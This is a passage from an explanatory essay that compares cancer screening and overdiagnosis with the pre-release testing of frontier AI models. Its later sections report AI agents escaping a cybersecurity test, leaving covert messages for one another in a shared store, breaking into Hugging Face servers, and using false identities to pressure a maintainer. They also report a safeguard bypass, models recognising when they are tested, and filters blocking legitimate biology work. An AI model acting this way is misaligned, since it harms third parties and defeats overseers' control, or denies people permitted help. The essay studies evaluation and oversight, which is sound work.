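Politicians have continued to press for screening. In an October 2026 parliamentary debate, the MP David Chadwick called for a national screening programme and described a constituent who had learned at 56 that he had terminal prostate cancer (Mansfield, 2026, *MP demands prostate cancer screening after constituent diagnosed with terminal illness*). In November the former foreign secretary David Lammy became an ambassador for Prostate Cancer Research and backed wider screening of high-risk men. A single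 case cannot show whether a PSA test would have found the cancer in time. But MPs cannot point to a man who avoided needless surgery because he wasn't screened, since neither they nor the man himself could know that he had.

### Why doctors fear a missed cancer more than overdiagnosis

The harm from overdiagnosis is also hard to prove in court. A patient whose doctor diagnosed a cancer late can point to the appointment at which a test might have found it. But once a surgeon has removed a cancer, an overdiagnosed patient can't prove it was harmless, and is more likely to thank the doctor than to sue.

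In *Winners and Losers*, a 2004 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the American family doctor Daniel Merenstein described being sued. As a trainee in 1999, he had discussed the benefits and harms of PSA testing with a 53-year-old man, and the man was not tested. Another doctor later ordered the test without discussing it, and the man turned out to have incurable prostate cancer. The man's lawyer argued that Merenstein should simply have ordered the test, as most doctors in Virginia did. The jury cleared Merenstein but found his training programme liable for $1 million. American medical advice now recommends the kind of conversation he had, which should make a similar claim harder to win.

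*Screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard and Chiolero, 2015) lists fear of litigation among the causes of overdiagnosis, and the survey of gynaecologists gives this some support. Of the 231 who recommended ovarian screening, 37% did not think its benefits outweighed its harms. About one in six thought it prevented no deaths and could harm women. Wegwarth and Gigerenzer suggest defensive medicine or conflicts of interest as explanations, but they did not ask the doctors why they recommended it.

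In the earlier survey on cascades of care, fewer doctors mentioned fear of being sued than said they were following the usual practice around them. Neither survey shows how many fewer tests doctors would order if patients could not sue. The usual practice may itself have grown out of fear of lawsuits, or it may have other causes that legal reform would not change.

### Who earns money from screening?

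A hospital can offer free scans and still profit from the treatment that follows. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes this incentive in Taiwan, where national insurance paid for lung operations but not for general lung screening. Between 2000 and 2018, claims for lung surgery in women rose from about 800 to 8,000 a year. The insurance records do not identify which women had been screened, so the link to screening is an inference. But the rate of late-stage cancer stayed stable, so a real epidemic is unlikely to explain the tenfold rise in surgery.

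Tesser points out that doctors in Brazil's public health service earn nothing extra from screening, but they get the same emotional reward from patients who do well. So money can't be the only reason doctors favour screening. Charities also have a financial interest. Prostate Cancer Research asked readers for regular donations in the same update that reported its defeat, and earlier donations had paid for the York economists' critique of the committee's model.

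Supporters of blood tests that look for many cancers at once have already changed American law. Medicare had no clear way to cover these tests. On February 3, 2026, President Trump signed a spending package that creates one. Ripon Advance's *Arrington’s early cancer detection screening bill becomes law* reports that the original bill had more than 338 cosponsors in the House and 60 in the Senate.

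Under the law, Medicare could start paying for multi-cancer early detection tests in 2028, but only for those the Food and Drug Administration has approved, according to the Office of Rep. Richard Hudson's *Hudson Applauds President’s Signature on Bipartisan Multi-Cancer Early Detection Law* (2026). People who are 68 or older at the start of that year will not qualify unless the test later earns a top federal rating, according to LegisLetter's *S. 339* (2026). Medicare generally begins at 65, so most of those eligible at first will be 65 to 67.

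Congress created a way for Medicare to pay for cancer screening tests like Galleri seven months before the full results of the NHS-Galleri trial, which found no overall fall in late-stage cancer. Members had good reason to want a way to pay for a test that might work. But once Medicare covers a test, ending that coverage will mean taking a benefit away from people who believe in it.

### The case for the campaigners

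Campaigners have also helped to win screening that works. In the 1960s, parents' groups lobbied American states to require the PKU test, though many doctors thought this premature. The test has since protected thousands of children from brain damage. In England, stronger public pressure might have saved lives by shortening the ten-year delay before stool testing for bowel cancer began.

Some campaigners fund the research themselves. Prostate Cancer UK's *It's a “no” to mass screening today* (2025) describes TRANSFORM as the charity's own £42 million trial. The charity already says the trial will pave the way to routine testing for every man, which assumes a favourable result, but the trial could also prove the charity wrong.

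Patients may also weigh the harms differently from a committee. Dannhauser, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, surveyed 603 British adults in December 2024 and found that 93% thought routine cancer screening was almost always a good idea. Three quarters would want a test for a cancer so slow-growing that it was unlikely ever to trouble them, and 65% would want one for an untreatable cancer. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel and more than half had degrees, so they don't represent the whole country.

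More people had heard of slow-growing cancers than in a similar survey in 2012, yet most still wanted the test. Dannhauser and colleagues think trust, personal values and hope for future treatments may explain this, along with gaps in knowledge. Some people may just want to know, and a committee has no special authority to call that a mistake. But 78% also believed that treating cancer early saves lives most or all of the time, which is a factual claim and too optimistic for several cancers. The health service no longer does much to correct this belief, and its 2025 breast screening leaflet dropped the overdiagnosis figures that earlier versions gave.

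Sceptics have interests and biases too. *Misinformation and Facts about Breast Cancer Screening*, a 2022 essay, accuses opponents of trying to limit access to mammograms since the 1950s, probably to save money. Governments and insurers do save money when they refuse to fund a test. This financial interest is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it can't explain why the ovarian trials found no benefit.

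*The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (Grannis, 2026) calls overdiagnosis a myth created by a few people who provide no patient care. Tumours in some Japanese infants disappeared without treatment, which is enough to refute this claim. Working away from patients can even help a researcher recognise overdiagnosis, because it is invisible in the clinic. But that distance may also make it easier to underrate the fear and suffering that advanced cancer causes.

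*Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 publications and found that health professionals who were enthusiastic about screening tended to see overdiagnosis as negligible, while sceptics tended to see it as a serious harm. Either group may be fitting the evidence to a conclusion it has already reached. For example, Gøtzsche and Jørgensen's public summary of the mammography trials went beyond what their own figures supported.

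### How programmes have been cut back

Japan could end neuroblastoma screening because large studies abroad had counted deaths, and because doctors had watched untreated tumours shrink, which let them see overdiagnosis in individual patients. Doctors can almost never see this when they treat every tumour they find. It also helped that the government ran the programme and could stop it.

Britain has reduced some screening by introducing a better test. Its cervical programmes adopted HPV testing, and Scotland lengthened the interval between tests from three years to five in 2020, as England and Wales have since done. The Indian trial showed that women who test negative for HPV stay at low risk for longer than women with a clear smear, so they can safely be tested less often. The health service also dropped sigmoidoscopy from bowel screening, although trials had found that it reduced deaths.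 By then it was offering the newer stool test instead and lowering the starting age from 60 to 50, so people could still be screened.

Thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea fell sharply after doctors objected publicly to screening. There was no national thyroid programme to close, so the fall suggests that many patients and colleagues were willing to listen. American gynaecologists have had clear advice against ovarian screening since 2012, but each still decides what to recommend.

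Insurers have limited control over screening. Gao and colleagues urged Taiwan's national insurance to keep refusing to pay for general lung screening, but hospitals could still offer cheap scans, and the insurer could hardly refuse to pay for surgery once a patient was diagnosed with cancer.

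## How are frontier AI models tested before release, and how often are the tests wrong?

Developers look for warning signs before they release an AI model because no equivalent of a cancer trial can show whether it is dangerous. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, describes how the company looked for such signs in Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with looser and tighter safeguards, respectively.

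### From a path to harm to a verdict

A dangerous capability evaluation starts with a path to harm, a description of who might misuse the model and what they would need from it. Anthropic considered two paths for chemical and biological weapons. In one, someone with basic scientific training uses the model to make a known weapon. In the other, a well-funded team develops a new weapon without recruiting any of the few specialists who could normally help.

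A model crosses the threshold for the first path, CB-1, if it can significantly help a person with basic training, and the threshold for the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialist. Neither definition includes a test score that a model must reach.

Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks in place of some of the steps. The table shows the automated tasks and the level of performance that Anthropic would consider notable.

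| Stand-in task | Threshold it informs | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, first task | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to obtain a virus, second task | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.22, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety checks | CB-1 | Success for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
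| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Reached |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Reached |

Anthropic also asked experts to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third rated its help 0.

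The results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A model that refuses a task looks the same as one that can't do it, so Anthropic ran many of the tests on an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Experts could use it with web search and research tools, and the model had eight attempts at the RNA task.

In the last step, the developer judges whether the model has crossed each threshold, leaving a safety margin. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. It decided that the model did not cross CB-2, even though the model had reached the notable level on both automated tasks for that threshold. Experts had found that the model made over-optimistic plans, made mistakes that only a specialist would catch, and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic describes the automated tests as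 "necessary but not sufficient", so its decision on CB-2 rested largely on people's assessments of the model's work.

### Why nobody knows the error rates

A false positive would be a finding that a model crosses a threshold when it doesn't, and a false negative would be a finding that it doesn't cross the threshold when it does. Researchers measure how often a medical test makes these errors by comparing its results with a reference test, such as a biopsy or years of follow-up, that shows who has the disease and who doesn't.

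AI evaluators have no confirmed dangerous models to try their tests on, so they can't estimate sensitivity. They also have few models of any kind, so any estimate of how often a test wrongly flags harmless models has a wide margin of error. Even if an evaluation had cleared 20 models in a row and all 20 were proven harmless, that record would be weak evidence, because an evaluation that wrongly flagged 14% of harmless models would still clear all 20 about one time in 20. The real margin would be wider because developers build each model on what they learned from the last, so the same mistake could recur.

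Frontier AI testing also lacks a reference test. The most direct one would be to give the model to people who want to build a weapon and see whether they succeed. Waiting to see what happens after release is a poor substitute, because if no attack follows, the reason may be that hardly anyone tried or that safeguards prevented it. False positives are even harder to discover, because once a developer restricts a model, nobody learns what people would have done with the unrestricted version. Overdiagnosis is hard to recognise for the same reason when doctors treat every tumour they find.

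Even after a perfect experiment, two evaluators could agree on everything a model can do for a biology student but disagree about whether that help is significant, and so whether the model crosses the CB-1 threshold. Researchers can, however, look for signs that the tests are biased in one direction.

### Do the tests overstate the danger?

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight developers had published. Models scored so highly on most of the public written tests, known as benchmarks, that their scores no longer distinguished them. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous. In one benchmark, for example, the model must find errors planted in published laboratory procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

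The virology questions in the table were meant to be harder and to test practical knowledge that people can't find online. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on them, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. Developers have since adopted newer tests that combine biology with programming, but *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models already match or exceed experts on those too. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA design task because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

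Developers sometimes doubt a worrying test result. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. These objections are reasonable, but both weaknesses existed before the model was tested.

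An uplift trial measures practical help more directly, by comparing what people can do with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large one, run in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

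Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62.

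The result surprised subject experts and forecasters with strong records, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

But the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished in either group that the researchers had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one, like the mammography trials whose margins of error included both no effect and a worthwhile one.

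Models of the same generation helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that both groups attempted. The two studies measured different things, so 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable, but together they are the best sign that tests done on a computer overstate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

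Most other uplift trials have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants. When a small trial finds no effect, a developer can wrongly take that as reassurance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model did. The trial involved no laboratory work, its result was not statistically significant, and one participant's score was an outlier. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Such a trial can't support that conclusion, though Reflection lists the trial's limitations and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

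### Do the tests understate the danger?

People often get worse results with a model than it can produce alone. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. A determined attacker with months to practise might do better. However, participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone may not be enough.

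Automated tests have their own limits, because a model's score depends on how much time and help it gets. In the RNA task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of computing time and one million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In a second version of the task, the model had up to 24 hours, two million tokens and eight scored reports from an older model's attempts, and it did better on every measure. The first score may therefore be far below what the model could achieve with more time and help.

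Even with the safeguards removed, the version that Anthropic gave its experts still refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks. Anthropic also suspects that the weaknesses the experts found were somewhat worse in that version than in the finished model. Those weaknesses were why Anthropic had decided that the model fell short of CB-2. It saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its verdict, but with modestly less confidence.

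A model can also become more useful after release without changing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that software that lets a model plan its work and operate other tools can raise its abilities above those of the bare model. METR points out that outsiders may need months to build such software, by which time the evaluation is over. Evaluators therefore have good reason to expect a test before release to miss something, but they can't work out from this how much to allow for.

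Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which a blood sample cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this recognition may be more common than the company believes.

### Benchmarks, uplift trials and deaths

A benchmark score resembles a surrogate endpoint such as cancer stage. An uplift trial is closer to a trial that counts deaths, because it measures whether people achieve something in practice.

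The study still falls short of measuring the real outcome. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also split the work into separate tasks that were simpler than the real ones. These choices could make AI look more useful than it would be to an attacker, for example if getting the materials is the main obstacle. But eight weeks of part-time work may have been too short for the benefit to show.

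Researchers can't test the remaining step by experiment, so they have to ask for opinions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecasts of the danger moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. Such agreement helps governments plan, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong, as most of them were about the trial.

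Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to link the two kinds of test. They define uplift as a ratio:

Uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

Researchers would collect uplift trials of several models and fit an equation that predicts this ratio from the models' benchmark scores:

Predicted uplift = (β₁ × first score) + (β₂ × second score) + …

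Each weight β is the amount the predicted uplift changes when that score rises by one point. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift in a day and run the slow trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift is worrying.

This would turn benchmarks into tested surrogates, but as in medicine, that takes several trials, and there are far too few so far. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch between models, so it produced a single uplift figure for a mixture of models, which can't show how uplift changes with benchmark scores. An equation fitted to old models might also fail for new ones. For instance, if models stopped recommending the wrong materials, their uplift could jump while their scores on a saturated benchmark hardly moved.

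Vaccaro and colleagues also want uplift trials to put more weight on avoiding false negatives than most research on human behaviour does, because missing a real uplift could be catastrophic. They suggest that a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, such as a fivefold increase. A developer who wants to say that a model is safe should have to show that the uplift is below that level, not just that a trial found no difference. By this standard, the laboratory trial was more reassuring than its main result suggests, because its pooled estimate probably rules out an uplift of more than 2.6-fold for novices doing a typical task of this kind with the models of mid-2025.

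Those models are already old, since METR counted four launches of frontier models while the trial was running. Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5.1 on November 9, 2026, ten weeks after the date on the Mythos 5.1 system card, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, but developers usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and deciding how to release it.

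METR therefore suggests running large trials about every six months, testing several models at once, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. This looks affordable, since METR puts the cost of one leading biology benchmark at $2.9 million. This approach would work less well for models that anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw them if a later trial reveals a problem.

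### Can the tests support the decisions that rest on them?

Defenders of the present tests can point out that without them developers would have to guess. When models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, developers had a sound reason to rule out serious danger. The laboratory trial later showed that forecasts had been too high. Ho and Berg thought there was only weak evidence that AI could help amateurs build weapons, but they still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions for an earlier model in 2025, because the tests could no longer rule out the danger. As with the treatment threshold in medicine, weak evidence can justify a precaution if a miss would be far worse than a false alarm.

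Critics reply that outsiders can't tell how the evidence leads to the verdict. Ho and Berg point to an uplift trial of that earlier model, in which people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, which would be 125%, and had not published the scale that might explain it. Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings delays and restrictions. They would trust outside testers more, but those testers often don't get access to a model before its release.

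In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the newest model. He quotes a planning exercise from the model's system card in which graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision and thinks most such decisions have been good, but he wants to know what number would have changed it. He also doubts that this method will give warning before a dangerous model arrives.

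His question is fair, and it applies more to negative verdicts than to positive ones. Saturated benchmarks and small trials are enough for a developer to treat a model as dangerous on the grounds that the tests can't rule it out. To clear a model, the developer has to show that the danger is absent. Low scores used to show that, but Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on five of the six automated tasks in the table. The case for clearing it on CB-2 now rests on a small number of experts who found its ideas unoriginal and its judgement poor. They may well be right, but the three chemists whose ratings Anthropic describes disagreed on whether the model was as good as a specialist or no better than a textbook. In June, Anthropic had already called its CB-2 verdict on the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones.

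## What follows a positive or negative AI test, and what harm can it do?

A worrying test result rarely makes a developer scrap a model. Anthropic's assessments showed that Claude Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The company released it on June 9, 2026, with filters that blocked almost every question about biology. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A developer can also delay or withdraw a model after a worrying result. A reassuring result makes it easier to release a model widely.

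### Filters that block the wrong people

The filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When one flags something, a less capable model answers instead of Fable 5. A positive test of the model therefore leads to a second test, of every request, and hardly any of the people making those requests are dangerous. Suppose 10 in a million biology requests come from someone planning an attack. A classifier that catches nine of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 harmless requests per million.

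Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many such errors and accepted them to release the model sooner. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited, but Fable 5 still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for their research.

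A false alarm may do little harm when a student gets an answer from a weaker model instead, but it can do more in an emergency. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Switching models limited the damage from the false alarm, but attackers can use GLM-5.2 too, so the safeguards may have prevented less harm than they seemed to.

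In higher-risk cases, OpenAI may pause an answer from GPT-5.6 after a classifier raises an alarm, while a larger model reads the whole conversation. Like a repeat scan, this second check takes time but may spare some people a needless refusal.

Users also need to know when a filter has affected their answer, because otherwise they may mistake a weakened answer for the best the model can produce. Anthropic at first hid the limits on Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. It later apologised and made them visible, according to Fortune (2026).

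It can be hard to tell even afterwards whether a block was a mistake. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes a flagged request for help with a grant proposal on gain-of-function research (giving a virus new abilities) on chikungunya. Despite the headline, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called such cases "incredibly nuanced", because vaccine research can look much like weapons research.

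### Why did the government force two models off the market?

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

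According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The evidence was therefore a safeguard failure after release, not a new result from a dangerous capability evaluation.

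Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass was real but gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But it reported on the day of the order that other public models could find these vulnerabilities, so the government could have checked this before acting.

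*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Users lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks and got it back with stricter filters because of a weakness that may have posed no extra danger.

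### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Later in June, officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. The reported reason was the model's general level of capability rather than a particular failure.

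OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of the model, below the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI cautioned that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

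The GPT-5.6 preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, then did more testing, and OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration had given the "green light", but a White House official denied that OpenAI needed permission. OpenAI also called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but it objected to making such limits routine because they keep useful tools from defenders as well as attackers.

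A 13-day delay, during which some companies had access, is a fairly mild response to uncertain evidence. The government responded more severely to Fable 5, although the reported weakness was narrow and Anthropic could compare it directly with what other models could do.

### Can a reassuring test give false confidence?

OpenAI's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol soon looked less reassuring. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder at Hugging Face was a group of its own models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. The models had combined previously unknown flaws in real systems into a working attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took this as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level.

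The incident doesn't prove that the verdict on Sol was wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model of similar scale. Agents running Sol did, however, reproduce one exploit and copy some private data. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps.)

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They pooled discoveries and divided up the work, which OpenAI says may have let them do much more than any one agent could alone. A test of agents working separately could not have shown how capable they were together. OpenAI had not treated the reassuring result as proof of safety, however, and it added safeguards before releasing Sol.

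OpenAI also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a resulting outage in early July did not understand how serious this was. They blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the software store, and the company resumed cybersecurity tests. They carried on because they saw no obvious problem, like a patient who ignores a new symptom after a clean scan.

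### When the test itself causes harm

The Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI was trying to measure how dangerous its models were. Testers often turn off a model's safeguards and set it very hard tasks to see the most it can do. The risk of the test therefore tends to grow with the capability being measured, whereas a mammogram gives a similar dose of radiation whether or not the patient has cancer.

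According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and, in OpenAI's own systems, read 956 stored secrets. They were looking for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

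The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a separate incident in July. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

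Errors in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within its intended limits. These errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed. But 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it by mistake. Anthropic searched its records for other cases and used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, but found nothing else as severe.

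In October, Anthropic reported less serious actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Some of the cases came from internal use rather than testing.

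After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions on which the company resumed them. Testers should normally cut off internet access, check that every task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. These precautions make accidents less likely. But real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model could help them do. AISI still plans to allow access when it can justify the risk.

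### Can a capability be overdiagnosed?

The AI equivalent of overdiagnosis would be correctly finding a capability that would never have led to harm. Perhaps nobody who wants to cause harm ever uses it, or attackers can't get the materials they need. The Amazon report may be the best example so far. Fable 5 did find the vulnerabilities, so the result was not a false positive, but attackers could apparently have got the same help from weaker models.

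With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a scale for deciding which safeguard bypasses matter, much as pathologists grade tumours. It scores a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it make possible?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

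The Amazon method would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison is right. An agreed scale might have prevented the June withdrawal, although the companies writing it stand to gain from low scores. The first question also has a weakness, because if five models give attackers the same dangerous help, restricting any one looks pointless, even if restricting all five would prevent attacks. Each release can then make the next one look harmless by comparison.

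Overdiagnosis is also harder to establish for a whole model than for a tumour. A tumour can harm only the patient who has it, but millions of people may use a model. Even if nearly all of them use a capability harmlessly, one person could still use it to cause a disaster. The concept of overdiagnosis therefore fits a narrow finding like Amazon's better than a broad ability to help make weapons.

### Are false alarms cheap beside a catastrophe?

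Anthropic defended its broad biology filter by arguing that a wrongly blocked question causes frustration, whereas one successful misuse could be catastrophic. The treatment threshold from medicine shows how strong this argument can be. If preventing a catastrophe does 10,000 times as much good as a needless restriction does harm, the restriction is justified whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.01%.

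That calculation assumes that the restriction would prevent the catastrophe. If attackers could usually switch to another model, so that the restriction prevented only one catastrophe in 100, the threshold would rise to about 1%. Restricting one model is therefore easier to justify when it can do something that no other available model can.

Setting the threshold very low also makes testing less useful. If even a good result can't bring the estimated danger below the threshold, the test can still help the developer choose safeguards, but it no longer affects whether to have them.

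Critics also say that false alarms deprive people of AI's benefits and lead them to ignore later warnings. The first objection is serious because needless restrictions on drug development can delay treatments that save lives. There is less evidence for the second. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. But the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them at the time, and the finding doesn't show that earlier false alarms led reviewers to dismiss correct warnings.

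The argument from unequal stakes best supports temporary, targeted restrictions on a catastrophic danger, such as the broad biology filter that Anthropic narrowed after two months. It gives much weaker support for cutting off an entire model over minor vulnerabilities that other models can find.

### Watchful waiting for AI models

Just as doctors can monitor a small prostate cancer instead of operating immediately, developers can release a model in stages while monitoring it for problems. OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. It reviews flagged accounts across several conversations because a single request from a security researcher can look the same as one from an attacker. Anthropic invited outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards and planned a team to monitor the main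 reporting channels day and night.

Watching works only if someone notices a problem in time to act. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of the security alert, but the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came eight days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

A preview without incident is also weak evidence that a wide release will be safe, because a small group of approved companies is unlikely to include many attackers. If misuse appears later, a developer can still cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did within hours on June 12.

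## Which conditions for worthwhile screening does frontier AI testing meet?

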